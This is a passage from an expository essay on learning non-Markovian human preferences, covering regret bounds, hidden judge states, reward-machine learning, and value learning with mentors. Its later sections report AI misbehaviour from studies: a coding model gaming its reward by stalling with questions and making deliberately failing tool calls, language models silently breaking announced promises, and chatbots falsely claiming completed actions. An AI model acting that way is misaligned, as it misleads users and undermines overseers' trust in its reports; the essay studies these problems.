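and every algorithm has a regret of at least order (d_P + d_T)·√K on some problem. In the worst case, when the preferences are the main difficulty, doubling the number of features means that any learner needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. The bounds differ by a factor of √H in the first term, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper one can be improved.

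The lower bound for comparisons follows from the lower bound for labels, because any algorithm that learns from comparisons can also learn from labels. Suppose an algorithm needs comparisons but people provide only labels. The learner can run two policies, report the successful episode as the better one, and toss a coin if both succeed or both fail. If the policies succeed with probabilities p and q, the first wins with probability (p − q + 1)/2, which is 0.65 for p = 0.8 and q = 0.5.

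These bounds limit the number of episodes but not the amount of computation. Chen and colleagues describe their algorithm as computationally inefficient. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats and runs the pair with the greatest uncertainty. Chatterji and colleagues give a computationally efficient algorithm for scores that are sums over steps, but it needs more episodes and assumes that the learner can explore every feature.

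All three papers also assume resets between episodes. When preferences depend on history, the judge would have to be reset too. If someone still resents a promise the robot broke in last week's episode, their judgment of today's episode depends on events that its features don't include.

### A judge with a hidden state

People's judgments can also depend on an inner state that changes during an episode. Someone reading a text may be amused by one paragraph and frustrated by the next. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. The reward at each step depends on the world state, the action and the person's inner state, which the learner cannot see. The person gives feedback at p of the H steps in an episode. Reward machines are a special case of this model in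 which the memory state is inside the judge.

Kausik and colleagues use a small example to show what a learner loses by ignoring the inner state. Adapted to a robot, the example has a lamp that starts out red and is then red or green with equal probability at each step. People want the robot to wait until the lamp first turns green and to work from then on. If the lamp is red at the third step, a robot that knows only the current colour and the step number can't tell whether the lamp was green at the second. It should work in half of these cases and wait in the other half, so it fails in at least a quarter of all episodes and has linear regret. A robot with one bit of memory, to record whether the lamp has been green, could succeed every time.

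Using the full history as the state would also solve the problem, but there are far too many histories. Kausik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the judge's inner state affects rewards but not the world. Their algorithm POR-UCRL, an optimistic method like UCRL2, estimates transitions for the S world states and learns only the reward as a function of the history. Its regret over T episodes is at most of order

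(p·S·√(HA) + Σ √(d_E·d_C))·√T,

where the sum is over the feedback steps, and d_E and d_C measure how varied the possible reward functions are. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and one verdict at the end, the first term in the brackets is about 90. For a score with d known features, the second term is about d.

The second term is very large if the designer knows almost nothing about the judge. Suppose the judge wants one secret sequence of ten digits. If the judge gives only a single verdict at the end, any algorithm's regret is at least of order √(10¹⁰·T), as long as this is below the maximum possible. But if the judge nods after each digit when all the digits so far are correct, the learner can find the sequence one digit at a time, in at most about 100 tries.

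The bound for POR-UCRL doesn't reflect this advantage, because the algorithm learns the reward for each step separately. Kausik and colleagues also prove a bound for GOLF, an older algorithm that links its value estimates for successive steps. In that bound, the relevant measure of difficulty is 10 instead of about 10¹⁰. Feedback during an episode can therefore reduce the number of episodes needed by far more than a better algorithm could when the only feedback comes at the end.

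The bounds assume that the history completely determines the judge's inner state, by a rule from a known class. They therefore do not cover a judge who is in a bad mood for reasons outside the history.

Kausik and colleagues also warn against treating each comparison as a reward to maximise. A learner that tries to make its first policy win as clearly as possible will run a good policy against a terrible one. Half of its episodes then come from the terrible policy, so its regret grows linearly. They instead run only policies that could still be optimal and, among these, choose the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

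### Recovering a memory from scores

Researchers can try to learn the hidden memory from examples by training a neural network. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues trained recurrent networks on complete episodes and their total scores. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step as its memory. Their best network predicts a reward for each step from the memory and the current step. Training adjusts both the memory and the predictions until the predicted rewards add up to the total scores.

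They tested it on five tasks where the visible state leaves out something that affects the reward. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted totals on new episodes. The figures for the last task use a different scale and cover only the best five of ten networks.

| Task | What the reward depends on | Error without memory | Error with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards | 130.8 | 0.6 |
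| Moving | The treasure moves left and right | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | The treasure pays only after the agent has fetched a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | The treasure pays more if the agent has spent longer charging | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | After 50 steps on the landing pad, the lander should take off and hover | 2.3 | 0.5 |

On the timer task, the typical error fell from about 11 points to less than 1. But predicting totals is easier than dividing them correctly among the steps. In the lunar lander task, memory reduced the error in predicted single-step rewards by less than 2%.

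Early and colleagues then trained agents on the predicted rewards and gave them the network's memory as part of the state. With the best network, the agents came close to agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden state, and did better than them on the timer and lunar lander tasks. The network was fairly robust to wrong scores. In all but one measurement, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the scores between episodes before its predictions became as bad as those of a network without memory trained on correct scores.

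A program produced all these scores, whereas people rarely rate an episode with an exact number. The researchers also knew that two numbers could store the relevant past in every task, so they gave the networks a memory of that size. Even so, in the key task the network's memory recorded where the agent had started as well as whether it had the key.

As Early and colleagues point out, a network's hidden state may represent either a genuine preference about the order of events or a bias in how people add up what they saw. A network trained on the judgments of the students in Kahneman's cold-water experiment might learn to store the worst and the most recent moment. Even if it predicted the students' choices accurately, that would not show whether those choices were a mistake.

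### Judges who disagree

With several judges, random errors partly cancel out, but shared mistakes do not. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare M sources of feedback, such as people or automatic raters, with one ideal judge. In each of K episodes, every source compares the learner's episode with one from a fixed reference policy. If the ideal judge would prefer the learner's episode with probability 0.7 and a source does so with probability 0.6, the source deviates by 0.1. Each source's total deviation over all K episodes is at most ω.

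Ignoring other factors, their algorithm has a regret of order √(K/M) + ω. They prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, the bound is 50 + 10 = 60. Pooling all answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse, with a regret of order ω·√K, or 1,000 here. The algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons where uncertainty is still high, since bias could do the most damage there.

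If each source is off by five percentage points in every episode, ω is 0.05·K and the regret bound grows linearly. Using 100 sources instead of four lowers the bound's first term from 50 to 10 but leaves the second at 500. Hiring more judges therefore does not correct a persistent bias that they all share, such as neglecting how long a painful experience lasted.

Even perfect comparisons reveal only differences between scores, since adding 5 to every episode's score leaves all comparisons the same. In the model of Shi and colleagues, every disagreement is also somebody's error, so if Ann thinks an old promise still counts and Ben thinks it doesn't, one of them must be wrong.

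When judges disagree, their majority may also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no score can represent. One person can have such preferences too. Suppose a robot's behaviour is better if it wins on at least two of three criteria:

| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on position and speed, Y beats Z on position and stability, and Z beats X on speed and stability. If all wins count equally, the best policy chooses each behaviour a third of the time, because no other policy beats it on average.

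Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study pairwise preferences in tasks that never end. They replace the reward for each state–action pair with a number for how strongly people prefer one pair to another, and they compare policies by how often each pair occurs in the long run. They prove that there is a policy, possibly randomized, that depends only on the current state and is as good as any history-dependent policy. A linear program finds such a policy in polynomial time. With 10 states and 4 actions, the program has 51 variables, while there are about a million deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

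But the judges in this model compare single steps, so they can't express a wish for Ann and Ben to take turns unless the state records who had the last turn. Adding that record can violate the theorem's main condition, which is that under any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, the process always ends up in the same set of recurring states. For example, a machine that always serves whoever had the last turn would serve Ann forever if she went first, and Ben forever if he did.

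If the machine accidentally serves the wrong person in 1% of steps, the condition holds again. Such accidents don't help with promises, because if the robot sometimes stumbles into the second room, it eventually breaks the promise under every policy, and the long-run comparison does not depend on how long the robot kept it.

### Finding the memory itself

A designer who doesn't know what people remember can have the learner search for a suitable automaton. The general model for this is the regular decision process, in which the next observation, which can include the reward, depends on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. Unlike in a reward machine, the past may also change what happens in the world. For example, people may lock the second room after the robot has been in it.

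*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) credits Cipollone and colleagues (2023) with the first efficient algorithm that has a PAC guarantee for learning such processes from recorded data. The guarantee holds only if any two memory states that are possible at the same step can be told apart from the recorded behaviour. Each pair has a sequence of later events whose probability differs most between the two states. The smallest of these differences across all pairs is μ₀, and the amount of data required is proportional to 1/μ₀. That amount can be very large because μ₀ may shrink exponentially as the number of memory states grows, so Deb and colleagues (2025) replaced μ₀ with a different measure.

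If the history affects only the reward, the learner can infer a reward machine instead, but errors in the recorded events may then lead it to the wrong machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, address this with a program called Prob-IRM:

1. Run some episodes and record the probability of each event at each step, given the sensor readings, and whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither.
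2. Turn these records into examples, with a penalty for leaving an example unexplained.
3. Find the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its description plus the penalties for unexplained examples.
4. Train the policy with this machine, and search for a new one if its predictions of success and failure become too inaccurate.

Suppose a machine with a description of length 12 fits every example, while one of length 6 fits all but a single doubtful example, which carries a penalty of 3. The learner selects the shorter machine because its total score is 9, which is lower than 12, so one sensor error does not add spurious memory to the learned machine.

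For the fourth step, the error after an episode is −ln q, where q is the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. The error is 0.1 for q = 0.9 and 3.9 for q = 0.02. The program starts a new search if the average error since the last search exceeds a threshold, and keeps the new machine only if it scores better than the old one.

Parac and colleagues tested the program on office errands in a grid world and on a task where the agent must touch moving balls in a set colour order. With noisy sensors, it performed about as well as learners with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network. However, the learner always received correct labels for whether an episode had succeeded or failed. If people provide these labels, the method relies on them to be consistent. Its machines reward only final success and penalise only final failure, so they do not cover graded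 preferences such as one point for every change of turn.

A learner can also do without an automaton and train its memory and its policy together. Let m be a list of numbers that the learner updates after every step, and let θ stand for all the adjustable parameters of the update rule and the policy. If G(τ) is the total reward for an episode τ, the expected total V changes with θ according to

∇V(θ) = E[G(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, m_t)],

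where the sum is over the steps t. A policy gradient method estimates the right-hand side from sample episodes and moves θ a little in that direction. The transition probabilities drop out of the formula because they do not depend on θ. It also doesn't matter whether the reward is Markov, since only the total for the episode appears. Kar and colleagues use such methods for their non-Markovian decision processes.

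The drawback is that small improvements may lead to a policy that is better only than similar ones, and at first there may be no success to improve on. If the policy must guess a secret sequence of ten digits and is judged only at the end, a random policy succeeds on average once in ten billion episodes. Until the first success, every episode's total reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero.

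### What the data cannot reveal

Some questions about a memory remain open no matter how much data the learner collects. Suppose the learner has two theories that differ only in what working alone earns after the robot has broken its promise. In the first, it earns 0 instead of 1 because people trust the robot less, while in the second it still earns 1. If the robot always stays in the first room, it never breaks its promise, so both theories predict the same judgments.

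Murjani and Patel prove that in such a case the odds between two theories never change. If the robot starts by assigning both equal probability, it still does so after a million episodes, and it cannot distinguish this from slow learning.

To tell the two theories apart, the robot must also take an action in the relevant memory state that the theories score differently. Suppose it enters the second room once, goes back and always works under supervision from then on. It has been in the state "broken", but supervised work earns 0.5 under both theories, so the judgments can't distinguish them unless the robot works alone after breaking the promise.

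In their own example, an agent can either wait or run down a corridor. Under one theory, the signal at the far end, left or right, matches the one the agent saw at the start, while under the other it is random. An agent that always waits reaches both memory states of the first theory, each with probability ½, but never learns which theory is true. Running once after seeing "left" would often be enough to tell, because a second signal of "right" has probability 0 under the first theory and ½ under the second.

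Murjani and Patel also provide an algorithm, PEC, that checks in advance whether a way of behaving can separate two theories. It runs both automata side by side on the same events, following only actions that the behaviour allows. If it reaches a pair of memory states where the theories predict different results for an allowed action, it returns the pair and the action. If there is no such pair, no amount of data from this behaviour can separate the theories, but running PEC with more actions allowed finds an experiment that can. Its running time is proportional to the number of pairs of memory states multiplied by the numbers of actions and observations. PEC agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of theories tested, and it took under five seconds when there were a million pairs of memory states.

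In three of their four test environments, μ₀ was exactly zero for the original behaviour, so the PAC guarantee of Cipollone and colleagues did not apply. In the fourth, the behaviour reached only one memory state at each step, so there was no pair to compare. The condition for the guarantee therefore held, but the data still couldn't distinguish the two theories.

Looking one step ahead does not reliably find a useful experiment, because in all four environments the first action of the right experiment revealed nothing by itself. Random exploration works when the experiment is short but rarely when it is long. With two actions to choose from at each step, a random policy carries out a particular sequence of eight actions about once in 256 attempts. In a corridor of that length, five episodes of the designed experiment typically gave odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the correct theory, compared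 with about 1.15 to 1 for five random episodes.

Episode length also matters. If people forgive a broken promise after 365 days, 100-day episodes produce the same data as they would if people never forgave it, so the learner can't determine whether the product process has an infinite diameter or a large finite one.

PEC needs two complete theories to compare. No one yet knows whether data can single out one automaton among all those of a given size. PEC also requires a finite set of possible observations and probability estimates accurate enough to show which differences are real.

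The robot's missing experiment is to enter the second room, come back and work alone. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the robot would have to break its promise to find out whether people mind. It could instead show people a simulated episode in which a robot does this, and ask them to compare it with one in which the robot keeps its promise. This avoids breaking a real promise, but people would have to predict how they would feel if one were broken.

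## Consequences for systems that learn human values

A robot that asks people to compare episodes is a value learner, a system that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their choices, judgments or instructions. To learn from a comparison, the robot needs a model of how people choose. If that model allows only Markov rewards, the robot can misunderstand even someone who answers every question consistently.

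### Fitting a Markov reward to a wish for turns

In the usual model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person's score for an episode is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The logistic function then converts the difference between two episodes' scores into the probability that the person prefers one to the other.

Suppose someone always prefers the orders Ann, Ben and Ben, Ann to the orders Ann, Ann and Ben, Ben. Let a and b be the rewards for a turn for Ann and for Ben, and let

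p = 1/(1 + e^(−(b − a))).

The model gives the person's answers these probabilities:

| Answer | Difference in score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben rather than Ann, Ann | b − a | p |
| Ann, Ben rather than Ben, Ben | a − b | 1 − p |
| Ben, Ann rather than Ann, Ann | b − a | p |
| Ben, Ann rather than Ben, Ben | a − b | 1 − p |

The best fit maximises the joint probability of the four answers, p²(1 − p)². The maximum is at p = ½, so a = b. The fitted model predicts 50% for every comparison and gives taking turns the same reward as serving Ann forever, so a learner that maximises this reward may do either. Asking the same four questions a million times gives the same fit.

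An unbalanced set of questions makes things worse. If three quarters of the comparisons involve (Ann, Ann) and one quarter involve (Ben, Ben), the best fit is p = ¾, and b exceeds a by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The learner then serves Ben at every step, only because the designer asked about Ann more often.

A designer can notice the balanced failure because the person always gives the same answer while the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. A similar failure with promises is harder to notice. Suppose people compare the robot going into the second room with it staying out. In 90% of the comparisons, the robot has made no promise and people want it to go in. In the other 10%, it has promised to stay out and people want it to do so. If the state omits the promise, the best-fitting model predicts a 0.9 probability that people want the robot to go in. That prediction is right in 90% of the comparisons,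 but a robot that acts on it breaks every promise to stay out.

Newer models of choice do not solve this problem. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds the person's estimate of future reward from the episode's final state. This helps when someone judges a chess position by who will probably win. But the machine for Ann and Ben has only one state, so the added estimate is the same for all four orders and cancels. A third model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, which again gives one number for Ann and one for Ben, and the best fit is still 50%. Adding the number of changes of turn as a feature does solve the problem, since the predicted probability approaches 1 as the feature's weight grows.

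*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the gap by influencing people to answer as the assumed model predicts, rather than changing the model to fit people. This may remove confusion about what a question means, but someone who learned to score each step separately and add up the scores would no longer reveal a preference for taking turns.

### The case against trial and error alone

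Better models of choice let a value learner represent history-dependent preferences, but it still has to find out which ones people have. The earlier results suggest an argument about how it can do so:

1. What people want from a system depends partly on what has happened before.
2. The system acts on people while it is still learning what they want.
3. Some wrongs stay on the record and permanently lower the best result the system can achieve.
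4. Without further help, no learner has sublinear regret in every case where an untried action may be such a wrong.
5. So trial and error cannot be the system's only teacher.

The fourth premise is the result about an untried action that leads to permanently high or permanently low reward. The learner in that example was ignorant of the world, but a value learner can face the same problem even when it knows every physical fact. Suppose the robot once told Ben that it would stay out of the second room, and there is now better work to do there. The robot knows what will physically happen if it opens the door, but not whether Ben took its remark as a promise. Going in will be an improvement from then on if he did not, but will permanently reduce people's trust in the robot if he did.

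Physical traps alone would be enough to establish the conclusion. The first premise matters because it weakens an obvious defence of putting everything back after a mistake.

The second premise describes current practice in at least one product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the makers of the coding tool Cursor trained their model Composer on live users' reactions. They turned these reactions into rewards, adjusted the model, tested it and released the new version in about five hours. In one comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

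The argument concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that trial and error usually ends badly. Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the fourth premise into three groups: assuming the learner can recover from errors, giving it prior knowledge, and giving it outside help. The last two are consistent with the conclusion, because a learner with prior knowledge or outside help is not relying on trial and error alone.

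### Simulators and prior knowledge

A system could make its mistakes in a simulator, which developers can reset. Cursor's developers also train Composer in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well. However, they find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so they turned to live users. If a simulated user forgets a broken promise as soon as the system restores the files, the simulator has no trap, and a model trained there cannot learn about the real one. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general system will meet new situations after deployment, however well its developers trained it.

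Prior knowledge seems more promising, since language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people make, keep and break promises, but a model that knows about promises may still break its own. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in single-round games such as sharing a fishing lake. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their own announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

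The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. There was also no penalty for departing from an announcement, and some departures left the group no worse off. Newer models may behave differently, but the study shows that a designer cannot rely on pretraining alone and has to test whether a model acts on what it has learned. The robot also cannot work out from general knowledge of promises how Ben understood its remark.

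### Wrongs that people can repair

If people eventually forgive every wrong, the third premise is false. The learner's regret can then be sublinear, although slow forgiveness weakens the bound. Kosoy defends a cautious version of this reply in the discussion below *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, arguing that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so a guarantee that assumes recovery could hold approximately.

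Some data support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are actions such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example an email to a customer. Rare events add up, however. If each call independently had this chance, an agent would make at least one irreversible call in 100 with probability

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

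Most of these calls presumably do no harm. The larger problem is that Anthropic's model Claude classified each call on its own, without the sequence it belonged to. A file edit can be reversed, but if the agent had promised not to touch that file, restoring the old version does not undo the broken promise, and nobody could tell from the single call that a promise had been broken.

Whether a mistake is forgiven also depends on the judge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a repeated cooperation game, GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after one bad experience, even if the other player cooperated later. GPT-4 is an old model, and others behave differently. But some developers use AI feedback in place of human judges, and if the AI judge were equally unforgiving, a single mistake would be a trap.

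### A mentor who knows what people want

The mentors in the earlier theorems helped a learner avoid dangers in the world. In an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy asks whether a mentor can also teach the learner what to value. The learner knows neither the world nor the reward, but the mentor knows both. The reward may depend on the whole history, so the theory covers preferences about keeping promises and taking turns.

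The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and the reward. At each step it estimates how much each action could lose over the whole run. If every action might lose too much, it delegates to a mentor, watches what the mentor does and updates its beliefs.

What the learner can infer depends on how the mentor chooses actions. One suitable mentor is a "soft maximiser", which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the share of the total reward still achievable after the action and β measures how strongly the mentor favours actions with higher Q. Kosoy proves that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), where t is the learner's horizon, the learner's share of the achievable value approaches 1 as t grows.

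Kosoy illustrates this with three actions. One earns 1, one earns 0 and one leads to a trap where all later rewards are 0. The learner doesn't know which is which. Take a horizon of a million steps and β = 50,000, which is five times t^(2/3):

- The useless action loses one step's reward, a millionth of the total. The mentor therefore takes the good action only e^0.05 ≈ 1.05 times as often as the useless one, or about 51.2% of the time.
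- The trap loses everything, so the mentor enters it with a probability of about e^(−50,000).
- After 10,000 delegations, the learner has seen the good action more often than the useless one with a probability of about 99%. It then takes the action it has seen most often for the rest of the run.

The delegations lose about 5,000 steps' worth of reward, or 0.5% of the total. A learner that always delegated would lose nearly half.

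No human is as careful as this mentor, and Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistically strong. As with the earlier methods, the mentor must also remember any promise that affects the reward.

The essay weakens one assumption by allowing "corrupt states", in which the mentor's actions are no longer a reliable signal, for instance because the learner has manipulated the mentor or somebody has replaced them. The theorem still holds if these states can be avoided for a long time without losing much, and if the mentor acts as though corruption would make the learner do its worst from then on. The essay also considers mentors who have only beliefs about the world, in which case the learner approaches the best policy according to those beliefs, provided it is right to trust them. The mentor cannot tell the learner whether an action is a trap if nobody knows.

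In practice, people often act as mentors for coding agents. Anthropic found that its agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But experienced users tend to let it act without prior approval and interrupt it when something goes wrong. They automatically approve every action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and interrupt 9% of its turns, compared with 5%. Interrupting works well for a mistake in the code, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

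Asking for help can also become a way to avoid work. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

### Safe in the limit or safe throughout

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that even a value learner that interprets all evidence correctly is safe only in the limit, not with probability 1 throughout its life. Given the right observations, such a learner could come to believe almost anything about human values, including that everybody would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance that they will produce exactly those observations. In the long run, however, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level,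 which a competent learner should be able to handle.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". Its regret bound covers the whole run, including the learning period, as long as the mentor avoids traps and corrupt states and sometimes takes the best action. This is compatible with the cosmic-ray argument, which shows that the probability of disaster is not exactly zero, because Kosoy's bound requires only that the expected loss be small.

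Another participant in the discussion suggested a PAC guarantee, which would count the chance of cosmic rays toward the tolerated probability of failure. But a guarantee that the learner will be nearly optimal after some time T does not limit the damage it can do before T.

This matters for wrongs that stay on the record. Suppose a robot that has kept its promise so far breaks it at step n with probability 1/(n + 1). The risk per step goes to zero, yet the robot gets through N steps without breaking its promise with probability

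½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

so it is certain to break it eventually. If the risk at step n is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the robot keeps its promise forever with probability ½. The risk per step vanishes in both cases, so a useful guarantee has to limit the total risk over the robot's lifetime.

### What feedback on language models records

When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually use a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people prefer. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people normally judge only the last response in a conversation, with the earlier messages as context. A reward model that takes the whole conversation as input has this history in its state, so it can avoid the failure with Ann and Ben. If a chatbot promises in its second message to stop using jargon and uses it again in its fifth, the reward model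 can give the fifth message a lower score.

Systems that learn human values usually leave out the labeler's own history. Lambert notes that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, but training treats the labels as independent.

Promises to act after the conversation ends cause more trouble. If a chatbot answers "I'll remind you tomorrow", a person who judges the response immediately cannot know whether the reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested how models respond to 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. Four small open models, which had no tools for acting later, promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already in 45.9% of their responses. The automatic checker sometimes raised false alarms, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after correcting for them. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did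 so in only 4.4% of its responses, though it also served as the judge.

Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failures to 25.0%. When given a memory tool, they did not use it reliably. In 10.4% of responses with the tool, they falsely claimed to have done something, typically to have saved a preference. In the next conversation, neither the chatbot nor a reward model that reads only that conversation can see the earlier promise.

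One can add a memory that lasts across conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarise each user's past conversations in a "persona". A reward model then used the persona and the current conversation to rank 64 possible responses, and the chatbot learned from the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The persona is a memory state, but it mainly records tastes, such as a liking for statistics or a serious tone, so two users with the same tastes can have the same persona even if the chatbot promised only one of them a correction last week.

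A learner receives no penalty for any event that the feedback leaves out. Cursor's developers at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make incorrect calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, until the developers counted these calls as failures.

A memory for promises would need different entries from a persona. Tang and colleagues define a commitment by who owes what to whom, on what condition, by when, and what would release the debtor. A chatbot could store these details for each promise and give them to the reward model along with the conversation. The user would have to enter any release, because a chatbot that could release itself would be like the robot that declares its own promise unbroken.
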